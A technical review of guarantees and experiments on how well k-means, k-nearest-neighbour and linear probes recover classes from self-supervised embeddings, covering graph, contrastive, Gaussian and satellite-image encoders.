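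K-means has more trouble recovering a particular labelling when the encoder suits many tasks. Luthra and colleagues prove in the 2026 paper that if two balanced labellings are independent and both have small directional variance, the lines between class means in one must be nearly perpendicular to those in the other. For two yes-or-no labellings with equally distant means and $\tilde V=0.03$, the angle is at least about 70 degrees. Suppose an embedding encodes eight such attributes with equal strength, along perpendicular axes and with no other variation. The nearest-centroid classifier is then perfect for all eight tasks, but k-means with two groups has eight equally good solutions, because splitting the data by any one attribute gives the lowest possible sum of squared distances.

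## Guarantees for k-means and k-nearest neighbours

K-means recovers a given set of groups when each group lies close to a single point and those points are far apart. In *Consistency of spectral clustering in stochastic block models*, Lei and Rinaldo (2013) proved a lemma that quantifies both conditions.

### Spread within groups and distance between them

Suppose $n$ embeddings fall into $K$ true groups. Pick a reference point for each group. Let $S$ be the total squared distance from the embeddings to the reference points of their own groups, and let $\delta$ be the smallest distance between two reference points. The lemma implies that k-means with $K$ groups misplaces at most

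$$\frac{16\,S}{\delta^2}$$

embeddings, provided that this number is smaller than the smallest group. This assumes that k-means reaches the exact minimum of its objective. If the solver's result costs up to $1+\kappa$ times the minimum, the 16 becomes $16+8\kappa$.

The proof compares the k-means solution with the clustering that uses the true groups and their reference points. The total squared distance from the embeddings to their groups' reference points is $S$. The k-means solution minimises total squared distance, so the total from the embeddings to their assigned centres is at most $S$. Since $(a+b)^2\le2a^2+2b^2$, the squared distance between an embedding's reference point and its assigned centre, summed over all embeddings, is at most $4S$. An embedding is called bad if these two points are at least $\delta/2$ apart. Each bad embedding adds at least $\delta^2/4$ to the sum, so there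 are at most $16S/\delta^2$ of them.

All the other embeddings end up in the right groups. Two of them from different groups cannot share a centre, because that centre would lie less than $\delta/2$ from two reference points that are at least $\delta$ apart. If every group has at least one good embedding, then each of the $K$ groups has exactly one of the $K$ centres, and all its good embeddings share that centre.

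The condition on the smallest group matters in practice. Suppose 99% of the data belong to class A, half at $(0,1)$ and half at $(0,-1)$, and the remaining 1% belong to class B at $(5,0)$. A linear rule separates the classes easily, and so does k-NN with enough labels. But the average squared distance to the group centre is 0.99 when the data are grouped by class, and 0.25 when class A is split in two and class B is added to one of the halves. K-means minimises this average, so it puts about half the data in the wrong group, even though class B is five times as far from the centre of class A as any member of class A.

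Lei and Rinaldo use the lemma to analyse spectral clustering, which runs k-means on the leading eigenvectors of a graph's adjacency matrix. In the stochastic block model, nodes in the same community have identical rows in the matrix of edge probabilities. If the matrix of probabilities between communities has full rank, the $K$ leading eigenvectors of the edge-probability matrix place each community at a single point. The observed adjacency matrix is a noisy version of the edge-probability matrix. Lei and Rinaldo bound how far the noise moves the eigenvectors, up to a rotation, which does not affect k-means.

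For $K$ equal communities, with edge probability $\alpha$ within a community and $\alpha(1-\lambda)$ between communities, the share of misplaced nodes is at most of order

$$\frac{K^2}{\lambda^2\,n\alpha}.$$

The result requires that $K$ is known and that $n\alpha$, an upper limit on a node's expected number of neighbours, is at least of order $\log n$.

Spectral clustering uses only as many eigenvectors as there are communities. *Bias-adjusted spectral clustering in multi-layer stochastic block models* (2020) states the lemma for embeddings of any dimension, but extra dimensions can make $S$ much larger. In the earlier example of ten separate clusters in 1,000 dimensions, the average squared distance from an embedding to its cluster's centre is 495, and the squared distance between two centres is 20. The lemma's upper bound on the misplaced share is $16\times495/20=396$, which is useless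 because no share can exceed 1. With only the first ten dimensions, $S$ is zero and k-means recovers the clusters exactly.

### Link prediction and distances between scores

The result of Chen and colleagues on graph pretraining includes a guarantee for k-means, but with a different way of measuring distance. Their model scores each pair of nodes by

$$s_{ij}=b+z_i^\top Wz_j,$$

where $W$ is a learned symmetric matrix and $b$ is a learned constant. The score is the model's estimate of the log-odds of an edge, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when every score equals the true log-odds, and it rises at least quadratically as the scores move away from them. A loss close to the minimum therefore means that the scores are close to the truth on average.

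Even when the scores are exactly right, the embeddings of a community need not be close together. In the earlier example, community A has points at $(1,0)$ and $(1,5)$, and community B has points at $(-1,0)$ and $(-1,5)$. Let $W$ have a 1 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so that the scores ignore the second coordinate. Every pair within a community then has the score $b+1$, and every pair across communities has the score $b-1$. These scores can be exactly right, yet k-means on the embeddings groups the points by the second coordinate rather than by community.

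The scores themselves provide a better distance. The score profile of node $i$ is the list of its scores with all $n$ nodes. If the matrix $Z$ has the embeddings as its rows, this profile is $b\mathbf 1+ZWz_i$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. The constant cancels when we subtract two profiles, so their squared distance is

$$\|ZW(z_i-z_j)\|^2=(z_i-z_j)^\top G\,(z_i-z_j),\qquad G=WZ^\top ZW.$$

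In the four-point example, $G$ has a 4 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so the squared distance under $G$ is 0 within a community and $4\times2^2=16$ between communities. If we change the coordinates of the embeddings with an invertible matrix and adjust $W$ to match, the scores stay the same, and therefore so do these distances.

K-means under $G$ gives exactly the same groups as ordinary k-means on the score profiles. The distances agree by the formula above, and the centres agree because the average of several score profiles is the profile that the model would give to the average of their embeddings. Multiplying each embedding by the matrix square root $G^{1/2}$ and running ordinary k-means also gives the same groups, so there is no need to store the long profiles.

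We can now apply the lemma, using each community's true log-odds profile as its reference point. Let $E$ be the mean squared error of the scores over all pairs of nodes, and let $\Delta^2$ be the smallest mean squared difference between the true profiles of two communities. In the lemma, $S=n^2E$ and $\delta^2=n\Delta^2$. If every community contains more than a share $16E/\Delta^2$ of the nodes, exact k-means misplaces at most that share.

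The same proof strategy gives smaller bounds for rules that have more information. These are the bounds for three equal communities and a normalised score error $E/\Delta^2$ of 0.005.

| Rule | Information beyond the trained model | Bound on errors |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle linear rule | True log-odds profile of each community | 2% |
| Nearest centroid under $G$ | Very many labelled nodes | 3.5% |
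| Exact k-means under $G$ | Number of communities | 8% |
| K-means under $G$, at most twice the minimum cost | Number of communities | 12% |

The oracle rule compares a node with the true profiles, so it can err only if the node's own profile is wrong by at least half the distance between two communities. K-means also has errors in its centres, and its larger constant accounts for both kinds of error. These constants give upper bounds, so they do not show that k-means makes four times as many errors in practice. The usual k-means algorithm does not guarantee the factor $1+\kappa$, so neither k-means bound applies to it automatically.

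In the main synthetic graphs of Chen and colleagues, the edge probabilities are 0.10 within communities and 0.04 between them, which makes $\Delta$ about 0.80. A normalised score error of 0.005 then corresponds to a score error of 0.0032. Going by the ratio Chen and colleagues measured between score error and excess loss, reaching this error would require a cross-entropy about 0.00008 above the minimum. Under the theorem's worst-case constant, the cross-entropy would have to be within 0.0000075 of the minimum, before accounting for the statistical terms.

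The main experiments test the linear rules, not k-means. As the graphs grew, classification errors fell faster than score errors, so the bounds probably overstate the classification error once recovery is easy. In very sparse graphs, the classifier's error was close to chance and the theorem gave no useful bound.

### K-means on raw node2vec embeddings

*Community Detection Guarantees Using Embeddings Learned by Node2Vec* (Davison, Morgan and Ward, 2023) proves a result for ordinary distances between embeddings. Node2vec, a method from 2016, takes random walks through a graph and learns to distinguish pairs of nodes that appear close together on a walk from randomly sampled pairs. It gives each node $i$ two vectors, $u_i$ and $v_i$, and scores the pair $(i, j)$ as $u_i^\top v_j$.

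As in other models with two sets of vectors, the loss alone does not determine the distances. Davison and colleagues therefore assume that the two sets are balanced, meaning that $U^\top U=V^\top V$, where the rows of $U$ and $V$ are the vectors in each set. This leaves only rotations undetermined. A suitable penalty enforces balance without changing the scores, and gradient descent preserves it if training starts from balanced vectors.

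The proof shows that in graphs from a stochastic block model, the learned score for each pair of nodes approaches a value that depends only on the two nodes' communities. If the embedding dimension equals the rank of the matrix of these values, the vectors $u_i$ of each community approach a single point, up to a rotation common to all nodes. The k-means lemma then implies that the share of misplaced nodes goes to zero as the graph grows.

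One can calculate the distance between communities from their formulas. For equal communities with edge probabilities proportional to $p$ within and $q$ between, and walks that follow edges at random, the squared distance between the limiting points is

$$2\left|\log\frac pq\right|.$$

This is 1.83 for the probabilities 0.10 and 0.04, but only 0.19 if $p$ exceeds $q$ by 10%.

The absolute value matters. The formula also works when nodes connect mostly to other communities, as buyers do to sellers. Using the same vector for both roles, so that $u_i=v_i$, removes this ability. For two communities at $u_1$ and $u_2$,

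$$\|u_1\|^2+\|u_2\|^2\ge2u_1^\top u_2,$$

so the average score within communities can never be lower than the score between them. Davison and colleagues prove that with shared vectors, k-means recovers the communities if and only if $p>q$. When $p\le q$, the limiting embeddings contain no information about the communities. The matrix $W$ in the link-prediction model avoids this restriction because it can have negative eigenvalues.

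The node2vec guarantee covers the raw embeddings and needs no special metric, but it requires the embeddings to minimise the loss exactly, with each vector chosen freely within a size bound. It describes what happens as $n$ grows and gives no usable number for a particular graph. The guarantee of Chen and colleagues covers any graph encoder of bounded size, at whatever loss training reached, but only under $G$.

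In their simulations, Davison and colleagues used 64 dimensions, well above the dimension in the theorem, for at most five communities, and k-means still put most nodes in the correct community. On a network of political blogs, where ordinary spectral clustering did poorly, the k-means groups had a normalised mutual information of 0.75 with the known political sides (0 means no relation and 1 means identical groups).

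### InfoNCE encoders with binary outputs

The closest counterpart for images is *InfoNCE Loss Provably Learns Cluster-Preserving Representations* (Parulekar, Collins and colleagues, 2023), which studies the InfoNCE loss for encoders with $d$ outputs, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$. These encoders map every image to one of the $2^d$ vertices of a hypercube. A cluster contains all images with the same content, such as all pictures of dogs, including their augmentations.

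They make two main assumptions:

- **Intertwined augmentations.** Any available output function that splits a cluster also separates at least one image in that cluster from one of its own augmentations.
- **A perfect encoder exists.** Some available encoder maps each cluster to a single vertex and uses all the vertices equally often.

The first assumption restricts the encoder, much as HaoChen and Ma's condition does, and does not require two photographs to share an augmentation. If augmented dog pictures are intermixed in a complicated way, a simple function cannot split the dog pictures into groups without also splitting the augmentations of at least one picture.

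Under these assumptions, the encoders with the lowest InfoNCE loss are exactly the perfect ones. The theorem requires more than three outputs and a low enough temperature, but one negative sample is enough. The central step of the proof concerns encoders that never separate an image from its augmentations, for which the loss depends only on how often each vertex occurs. Parulekar and colleagues imagine flipping randomly chosen coordinates of every output, independently for each sample, and prove that each round of flips lowers the loss until all the vertices are equally common.

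If each cluster has its own vertex, embeddings from the same cluster coincide and those from different clusters are at least 2 apart. The k-means objective with $2^d$ groups is then zero only for the true clusters, and k-NN makes no errors once every cluster has $k$ labelled examples. With four outputs and 16 equal clusters, the lemma still applies if the encoder gets one coordinate wrong in fewer than 0.4% of the embeddings, because the bound must stay below 6.25%, the share of the data in each cluster.

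But the second assumption also allows several clusters per vertex. If the clusters are equal in size, their number must be a multiple of $2^d$, so there could be 32 clusters on 16 vertices. The minimum loss then puts two clusters on each vertex, so dogs and lorries might share one. K-means cannot separate them, even when asked for 32 groups, because there are only 16 distinct points. If a task gives the two clusters on every vertex opposite labels, every classifier that uses these embeddings is wrong half the time. Parulekar and colleagues also prove that a small neural network on the embeddings can solve every task in which each cluster has a single label, but this can hold only when no two clusters share a vertex.

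They show that the restriction on the encoder is also necessary. If the encoder can use any binary functions, then for some data there is an encoder with minimal loss on which every possible classifier has an error of at least 50%.

A second theorem does not assume that a perfect encoder exists, but it requires a stronger form of the first assumption, in which a function that substantially splits a cluster also separates many images from their augmentations. Under this assumption, an encoder that splits a cluster and spreads its outputs nearly evenly is not optimal if the number of negatives is at least a constant times $d\,2^d/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how badly the encoder splits clusters. Even without the constant and $\varepsilon$, this is 10,240 negatives for ten outputs and impractically many for 128. The theorem rules out some bad encoders but does not show that the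 best encoder places different clusters far apart. Standard encoders have continuous outputs, so neither theorem applies to them directly.

### Gaussian embeddings and neighbours within a radius

There are fewer results for k-NN. The best-known recent one is in *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025), which combines two losses. One brings the embeddings of different views of an image together. The other pushes the distribution of all embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction. *LeJEPA* argues that this distribution is the best choice when the later tasks are unknown.

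Its theorem about neighbours concerns a rule that averages the labels of all examples within a fixed radius $r$ of the query. (Ordinary k-NN fixes the number of neighbours, so its radius is larger where the embeddings are sparse.) The squared bias of the fixed-radius rule, averaged over queries, is approximately

$$\frac{r^4}{(d+2)^2}\,\tau_g^2\,J(p)$$

for small $r$ and embeddings of $d$ dimensions with density $p$.

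A short calculation explains the formula. Write $\eta(z)$ for the expected label at $z$. Averaging over a small ball around $z$ gives a result that differs from $\eta(z)$ by about

$$\frac{r^2}{d+2}\left(\nabla\eta(z)^\top\nabla\log p(z)+\tfrac12\nabla^2\eta(z)\right).$$

The first part arises because the query has more neighbours on its denser side, which pulls the average towards the labels there. The second comes from the curvature of $\eta$. If we ignore curvature and assume the slope $\nabla\eta$ varies randomly between tasks, with no preferred direction and variance $\tau_g^2$ in each coordinate, the mean square is the formula above with $J(p)=\mathbb E\|\nabla\log p\|^2$. $J(p)$ is a form of Fisher information. For a fixed total variance $V$, it is at least $d^2/V$, and only the isotropic Gaussian reaches that minimum.

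For example, with two coordinates and a total variance of 2, $J$ is 2 for the isotropic Gaussian and 5.6 for a Gaussian with variances 1.8 and 0.2. The isotropic embedding is best on average over directions, but not for every task. If the label changes only along the first coordinate, the bias from density is smaller by a factor of 1.8 for the stretched embedding.

Balestriero and LeCun describe the Gaussian as minimising the worst-case risk across tasks. For labels that change linearly with a given slope, it does minimise the bias in the worst direction. The neighbour theorem does not cover the worst case over all tasks, however, and there are other gaps between it and classification with k-NN:

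- **Bias only.** The theorem leaves out the error from having few neighbours. At the densest point of a standard Gaussian in 100 dimensions, a ball of radius 1 contains about $2\times10^{-80}$ of the data, so it would be empty for any realistic number of labels. A larger ball would contain neighbours, but the approximation assumes a small radius.
- **Smooth labels.** The calculation requires the expected label to change gradually. If the embedding determines the class, the expected label jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary, which is where k-NN makes its errors.
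- **No sphere.** Embeddings of length one have no density in the full space, so the theorem does not apply to them.

The paper also shows that, for kernel regression, which gives nearer examples more weight, the Gaussian minimises an upper bound on the squared bias. For linear probes fitted by penalised regression, it proves that unequal variances always increase the bias for at least one task, though they may reduce it for others.

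An isotropic Gaussian is a poor target for k-means. It looks the same from every direction, so any rotation of the best split into two groups is equally good, and the distribution doesn't determine which split is right. This is less of a problem with many clusters, because Balestriero and LeCun compare the distribution with a Gaussian only along random lines. If a thousand tight clusters have centres drawn from a Gaussian, their projections onto a line look nearly Gaussian, but k-means with a thousand groups can still find them.

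### Which neighbours an embedding must change

The share of wrong-class neighbours gives a more direct guarantee for k-NN. Let $\beta$ be the fraction of a point's $k$ nearest neighbours that belong to another class, averaged over all points. If all the other points have labels, a majority vote can err only when at least half the neighbours come from other classes, which happens for at most a fraction $2\beta$ of the points.

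*Discovering Dual-Origin Slow Wind from Solar Orbiter with Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Han and Yero Salazar, 2026) shows that an embedding that preserves every point's $k$ nearest neighbours leaves $\beta$ unchanged, however the data are divided into classes. If the embedding preserves all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the neighbour links, $\beta$ changes by at most $\varepsilon$. The proof only counts links, so the result holds in any number of dimensions. An encoder that substantially improves k-NN must therefore change which points are neighbours.

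If a margin separates the groups, so that every point is closer to all members of its own group than to any outsider, then $\beta$ is zero for those groups, provided that $k$ is smaller than the size of the smallest group. But a training method can impose a margin on any groups, including meaningless ones.

Han and Yero Salazar tested this on measurements of the solar wind, the stream of charged particles from the Sun. Their method, Solar-CDC, starts from k-means groups, trains an encoder to separate them by a margin, and repeatedly forms new groups from the embeddings. They compared it with t-SNE and UMAP, which aim to preserve neighbours, and with TriMap, which arranges points using comparisons within triples. The table shows $\beta$ for ten neighbours, measured with the groups Solar-CDC found and with three classes defined by published thresholds on the charge of oxygen ions.

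| Space | Solar-CDC's own groups | Published classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original measurements | 0.064 | 0.131 |
| t-SNE | 0.071 | 0.158 |
| UMAP | 0.084 | 0.197 |
| TriMap | 0.407 | 0.439 |
| Solar-CDC | 0.001 | 0.261 |

Solar-CDC removed nearly all the wrong neighbours for its own groups, as it was trained to do, but doubled their number for the published classes. The $2\beta$ guarantee for k-NN on those classes therefore went from 26% with the original measurements to 52%, which is useless.

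Tight clusters can also fail almost entirely to match the known classes. The best clusters in the TriMap embedding had a silhouette of 0.824 out of a maximum of 1. The silhouette compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. The same clusters had an adjusted Rand index of $-0.021$ with the published classes, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Solar-CDC had a silhouette of 0.869 and an adjusted Rand index of 0.385, but plain k-means on the original measurements already reached an index of 0.284.

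### Changing the metric

These results suggest three simple remedies for unsuitable distances: using a metric from the pretraining model, whitening the embeddings, or dropping dimensions. The example with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions shows how much their effects can differ. The entries are mean squared distances calculated from that example's eigenvalues.

| Distances used | Within a cluster | Between clusters | Increase |
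|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 990 | 1010 | 2% |
| Metric $G$ with $W$ equal to the identity, divided by $n$ | 495 | 515 | 4% |
| Whitened embedding | 1980 | 2000 | 1% |
| First ten dimensions only | 0 | 20 | Unlimited |

The metric $G$ is the best-supported choice when a model has a score function of the form $z_i^\top Wz_j$ and its scores are accurate, because the theorem then covers k-means directly. $G$ requires no labels, but it can hurt when the task depends on something the scores don't predict. When $W$ is the identity, $G$ gives more weight to directions in which the embeddings are already large. In the four-point example, it would increase the ratio of squared within-class distance to squared between-class distance from 6.25 to 78, so k-means and nearest neighbours would still fail.

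Whitening helps if the useful direction has much less variance than a few irrelevant ones, but it hurts when many low-variance directions contain only noise. Suppose two equally common clusters lie at $+5$ and $-5$ on one axis, and 100 other coordinates contain independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The k-means lemma limits the share of errors to 16%. After whitening, the noise in each of the 100 coordinates is as large as the signal, and the lemma's bound rises from 0.16 to 400, which is uninformative because the share of errors cannot exceed 1. The mean squared distance is now 200 within a cluster and 204 between clusters, with a typical variation of about 28, so a point's nearest neighbour is weak evidence of its class.

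Dropping dimensions works perfectly in the ten-cluster example because the ten largest eigenvalues belong to the clusters. But in the earlier example of two species with long chains of crops, keeping four dimensions would lose the information that distinguishes the species, whereas $G$ and whitening preserve it if they use an invertible matrix. A labelled validation set can reveal such a loss, but anyone using k-means without labels has to choose the number of dimensions from the embeddings alone.

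## How linear, nearest-neighbour and clustering scores compare in experiments

Linear probes and k-NN usually rank self-supervised image encoders similarly, even though a linear map could rearrange the distances that k-NN uses. In *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) tested 26 encoders pretrained on ImageNet, each a ResNet-50 or a ViT-B/16 vision transformer. They scored each encoder on ImageNet with a linear probe, with k-NN, and with fine-tuning on all, 10% or 1% of the labels. They compared the resulting rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the encoders in the same order. With standardised embeddings, the correlation between linear probing and k-NN was 0.99. Fine-tuning on all the labels agreed least with the other tests, with an average correlation of 0.79.

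The agreement held when Marks and colleagues repeated k-NN, linear probing and full fine-tuning on eleven other datasets. On datasets with new categories, the k-NN ranking correlated at 0.96 with the k-NN ranking on ImageNet and 0.95 with the linear ranking there, but only 0.62 with the ranking from fine-tuning. All the tests predicted rankings less well when the new images showed ImageNet's categories in different styles.

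### Similar rankings, different accuracies

Two tests can rank encoders identically and still give very different accuracies. *Clustering Properties of Self-Supervised Learning* (Weng, An and colleagues, 2025) reports linear-probe and k-NN accuracy for twelve pretraining methods, all with a ResNet-18 encoder and $k=5$. The table shows seven of them, with linear-probe accuracy first in each cell and k-NN accuracy second, in per cent. W-MSE whitens the network's output during training. BYOL and DINO use self-distillation, in which one copy of the network learns to predict the output of a slowly updated second copy. ReSA is Weng and colleagues' own method.

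| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 90.7 / 85.1 | 65.8 / 53.2 | 77.6 / 65.8 |
| MoCo-v3 (contrastive) | 93.1 / 89.5 | 68.8 / 58.2 | 80.4 / 72.8 |
| BYOL | 92.6 / 87.4 | 70.5 / 56.5 | 80.3 / 68.9 |
| DINO | 89.5 / 86.1 | 66.8 / 56.2 | 74.9 / 64.3 |
| Barlow Twins | 92.1 / 88.1 | 70.9 / 59.4 | 80.2 / 72.1 |
| W-MSE | 91.6 / 89.7 | 66.1 / 56.7 | 76.2 / 67.7 |
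| ReSA | 93.5 / 93.0 | 72.2 / 66.8 | 82.2 / 74.6 |

The linear probe scores highest for all twelve methods, with a lead of 0.5 to 5.6 points on CIFAR-10, 5.4 to 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 7.5 to 11.9 on ImageNet-100.

The methods also rank differently with a linear probe than with k-NN. On CIFAR-100, BYOL beats MoCo-v3 by 1.6 points with a linear probe but loses to it by 1.8 with k-NN. On CIFAR-10, W-MSE ranks eighth of the twelve methods with a linear probe and third with k-NN. The rank correlation between the two evaluations, calculated from these scores, is 0.78 on CIFAR-10, 0.87 on CIFAR-100 and 0.94 on ImageNet-100.

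These figures are compatible with the 0.99 reported by Marks and colleagues. Their 26 encoders include early methods that solve jigsaw puzzles or predict how far an image has been rotated, and these weak encoders rank near the bottom on any test. The twelve methods on CIFAR-10 have linear accuracies within 4.4 points of one another, so a small difference in how well a method suits k-NN is enough to change its rank. K-NN is therefore good for telling strong encoders from weak ones, but less reliable for choosing between two strong encoders for a linear classifier.

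On full ImageNet, with a small vision transformer and $k=20$, the gaps between linear and k-NN scores were narrower. DINO scored 72.5% with a linear probe and 67.9% with k-NN, and MoCo-v3 scored 72.5% and 67.7%. SwAV, which learns by predicting cluster assignments, scored 68.5% and 60.5%, the widest gap of the five methods tested.

### Satellite images: masked autoencoders and DINOv2

A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns by reconstructing hidden patches of an image. Its loss never compares embeddings, so the distances between them may be less useful than those of a contrastive encoder. *Less Is More* (Astruc, Gonthier and colleagues, 2026) gives paired scores for MAE and two methods that compare views, LeJEPA and the DINOv2 objective, a successor to DINO.

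To find out which satellite images are worth pretraining on, researchers trained ViT-B encoders from scratch on whole archives and on selected subsets, then averaged the scores on five classification tasks. For k-NN, they used each task's validation data to choose among five values of $k$ from 1 to 20, between Euclidean and cosine distance, and among several output vectors.

| Objective and archive | Images used for pretraining | k-NN | Linear probe |
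|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, worldwide | All | 57.3 | 63.8 |
| | 10%, most built-up | 61.0 | 67.3 |
| | 10%, near-duplicates removed | 60.2 | 65.7 |
| | 10%, chosen for diversity | 61.1 | 67.6 |
| LeJEPA, worldwide | All | 55.6 | 63.3 |
| | 10%, most built-up | 58.6 | 65.7 |
| MAE, United States | All | 61.9 | 69.0 |
| | 1%, random | 62.1 | 68.8 |
| | 1%, most built-up | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| | 1%, near-duplicates removed | 62.5 | 69.4 |
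| | 1%, chosen for diversity | 63.3 | 68.9 |

With DINOv2, the linear probe scores 5.5 to 6.5 points higher than k-NN, but the gain measured for each selected subset differs by at most one point between the two tests. Astruc and colleagues conclude that the k-NN results largely agree with linear probing. With MAE, the gap is similar, at 5.6 to 7.1 points, but the two objectives can't be compared directly because the archives differ.

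The exceptions are small. Among the MAE encoders, removing near-duplicates gave the best linear score and choosing for diversity gave the best k-NN score, but all five linear scores lie within 0.6 points of each other. With LeJEPA, selecting built-up areas scored higher than removing near-duplicates under linear probing but lower under k-NN. In a test on radar images, one subset raised the linear score from 59.6 to 60.3 but lowered the k-NN score from 54.0 to 53.5. Astruc and colleagues advise caution about small differences because they could do only a few independent training runs.

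### Clustering scores

Clustering scores agree less well with linear and nearest-neighbour scores. In *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, Lowe, Haurum and colleagues (2024) clustered the embeddings of 26 image datasets, using encoders pretrained only on ImageNet. They ran k-means, set to the true number of classes, and five other clustering procedures, in most cases after reducing the embeddings to 50 dimensions with UMAP. They scored the clusters by adjusted mutual information (AMI) with the class labels, where 0% is the level expected by chance and 100% is a perfect match.

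The table shows their results, averaged over the six procedures, for ImageNet-9, a set of 4,050 photographs in nine broad classes. The encoders in the last column were trained further on ImageNet labels.

| Pretraining | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ViT-B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 69 | 61 | |
| MoCo-v3 | 70 | 62 | 64 |
| DINO | 70 | 72 | 65 |
| VICReg | 69 | | |
| MAE, average of patch outputs | | 44 | 66 |
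| MAE, class token | | 38 | |

MAE did worst by a wide margin before fine-tuning and slightly better than the other two transformers after it. This suggests that its network had already learned information about the classes that did not show up as clusters. But fine-tuning changes the encoder, so it could have added that information. A linear probe on the frozen MAE embeddings would have distinguished between these explanations, but Lowe and colleagues ran no linear probes because of the computation required.

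Lowe and colleagues ran k-NN with five values of $k$ from 1 to 200 and votes weighted by similarity. The rank correlation between k-NN accuracy and the AMI of k-means was 0.48 to 0.51 for ResNet-50 encoders and 0.37 to 0.39 for transformers. The choice of $k$ hardly mattered. They conclude that clustering measures something different from k-NN and call the two tests "orthogonal".

That word is too strong for correlations of this size. The correlations also pool all the datasets, so they partly reflect differences between datasets rather than between encoders. Suppose a dataset has ten genera of ten species each, and an encoder's features identify an animal's genus but nothing more. Its k-NN accuracy on species would be about 10%, while clusters that match the genera would have an AMI of about 67% with the species labels. On a dataset labelled only by genus, the same encoder would score 100%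 on both tests. Testing whether k-NN and clustering rank encoders differently requires a separate correlation for each dataset, as Marks and colleagues calculated for k-NN and linear probing.

Low AMI can also mean that the clusters match something other than the labels. On photographs of house numbers, Lowe and colleagues found that clusters followed the colour and font of the digits more than which digit was in the centre. Judging by silhouette scores, these clusters were about as well separated as those in other datasets. On microscope images of breast tumours, clusters from the DINO transformer had an AMI of 14% with malignancy, 32% with magnification and 36% with the slide the image came from.

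Another dataset shows 200 kinds of object in different art forms, such as embroidery and graffiti. With ResNet-50, the clusters from DINO matched the art form (24%) better than the object (18%). The clusters from the encoder trained with labels matched the object better (34%, compared with 19% for the art form).

Clustering scores also depend on how detailed the labels are. Lowe and colleagues scored clusters of plant and animal photographs against seven levels of biological classification. For every encoder, AMI peaked at the level of class (such as birds) or order (such as beetles) and dropped sharply for broader groups and for individual species.

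### When embeddings gather by class

The pretraining losses favour placing augmentations of one photograph close together. In *Reverse Engineering Self-Supervised Learning* (2023), Ben-Shaul, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tracked whether different photographs of the same class also come together during VICReg training on CIFAR-100. They tested the nearest-centroid rule, not k-NN.

In the first comparison, each of 500 photographs was its own class, with 100 augmentations for fitting and 20 for testing. By 100 passes through the data, the nearest-centroid rule was at least 90% as accurate as a linear classifier at identifying the photograph, and this ratio then stopped improving. For the real classes, the ratio rose throughout training but reached only about 75% after 1,000 passes. On the training images, the nearest-centroid rule identified the photograph almost perfectly and the class about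 41% of the time.

The embeddings therefore clustered somewhat by class, but much more by photograph. An encoder trained with labels reached 100% nearest-centroid accuracy on its training images. On test images, though, the self-supervised encoder did slightly better than the supervised one, unless the supervised one was also trained with augmentation.

Ben-Shaul and colleagues also tested whether VICReg training improves linear accuracy equally for any grouping of the data. As alternative labels, they used a separate network's predictions at different stages of its training, which start out arbitrary and end up close to the real classes. Linear accuracy improved on the realistic labels and hardly at all on the most arbitrary ones. Compared with random labels, the class means moved further apart while the spread within classes stayed about the same.

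They credit the term in the VICReg loss that keeps coordinates varied and uncorrelated. During training, this term fell as class accuracy rose, while the term that pulls augmentations together hardly improved. A correlation within one training run does not establish a cause. Removing the term would not settle the question either, because VICReg needs it to stop all embeddings from becoming equal.

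K-NN can work even where clusters fail to match the classes at all. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a thesis completed in 2022, Doimo (2025) estimated how densely images fill the space at different layers of neural networks and grouped the images around the density peaks. In iGPT, a network that learns without labels by generating images, these peaks did not correspond to ImageNet categories. But in the middle of the network, where the intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which the data effectively vary) was lowest, an image's near neighbours belonged to the same class as the image.

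By contrast, the peaks matched the classes in a convolutional network trained with labels. A single peak at layer 34 had split into separate peaks for animals and objects by layer 97, and peaks for individual classes appeared around layer 140, close to the output.

k-NN would also have an advantage over k-means when a class forms several clusters, like the terriers and poodles in the earlier example. Weng and colleagues drew two-dimensional t-SNE maps of the CIFAR-10 embeddings from ReSA and found four clusters of birds and four of horses. The bird clusters separated ostriches, cassowaries, small birds and close-ups of heads. The maps are only suggestive, since t-SNE can make clusters look more distinct than they are.

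### Possible causes of the gaps

None of these studies isolates the effect of the pretraining objective. Lowe and colleagues compared one published encoder of each kind, and the encoders differ in more than their losses. Their results also depend on the network, as DINO gave the best self-supervised clusters with a transformer and the worst with a ResNet-50. Marks and colleagues found that encoders trained by masked reconstruction gained unusually much from fine-tuning compared with linear probing. They attribute most of this difference to the network, rather than to masked reconstruction producing good but non-linear features, as is commonly thought. Most of these encoders were transformers, and the transformer versions of DINO and MoCo-v3 showed the same pattern when compared with the ResNet versions.

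Weng and colleagues come closer to a controlled test, because the twelve methods they compare share a network, a batch size and a number of training passes. Their own method, ReSA, has a different training target from InfoNCE, which trains the network to match each image with exactly one partner in the batch. ReSA calculates the cosine similarities between the encoder's outputs for all images in the batch, turns them into weights, and trains the projection head to reproduce those weights, so it no longer pushes apart images whose encoder outputs are already similar.

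ReSA improved k-NN results much more than linear probing results. On CIFAR-100, it beat the best of the other eleven methods by 4.9 points with k-NN and by 1.3 with a linear probe. On CIFAR-10, the margins were 3.0 and 0.4. However, ReSA also uses weaker augmentation for one of the two views, so the new loss may not account for all of the improvement.

Better clusters can accompany worse linear accuracy. When Weng and colleagues replaced random crops with a fixed central crop in the view that supplies the weights, clustering scores rose more than with any other change, but linear accuracy fell substantially. Removing colour changes or blurring improved both clustering scores and linear accuracy. They used ImageNet-100 and kept the rest of the method the same, so the change in augmentation probably caused these differences.

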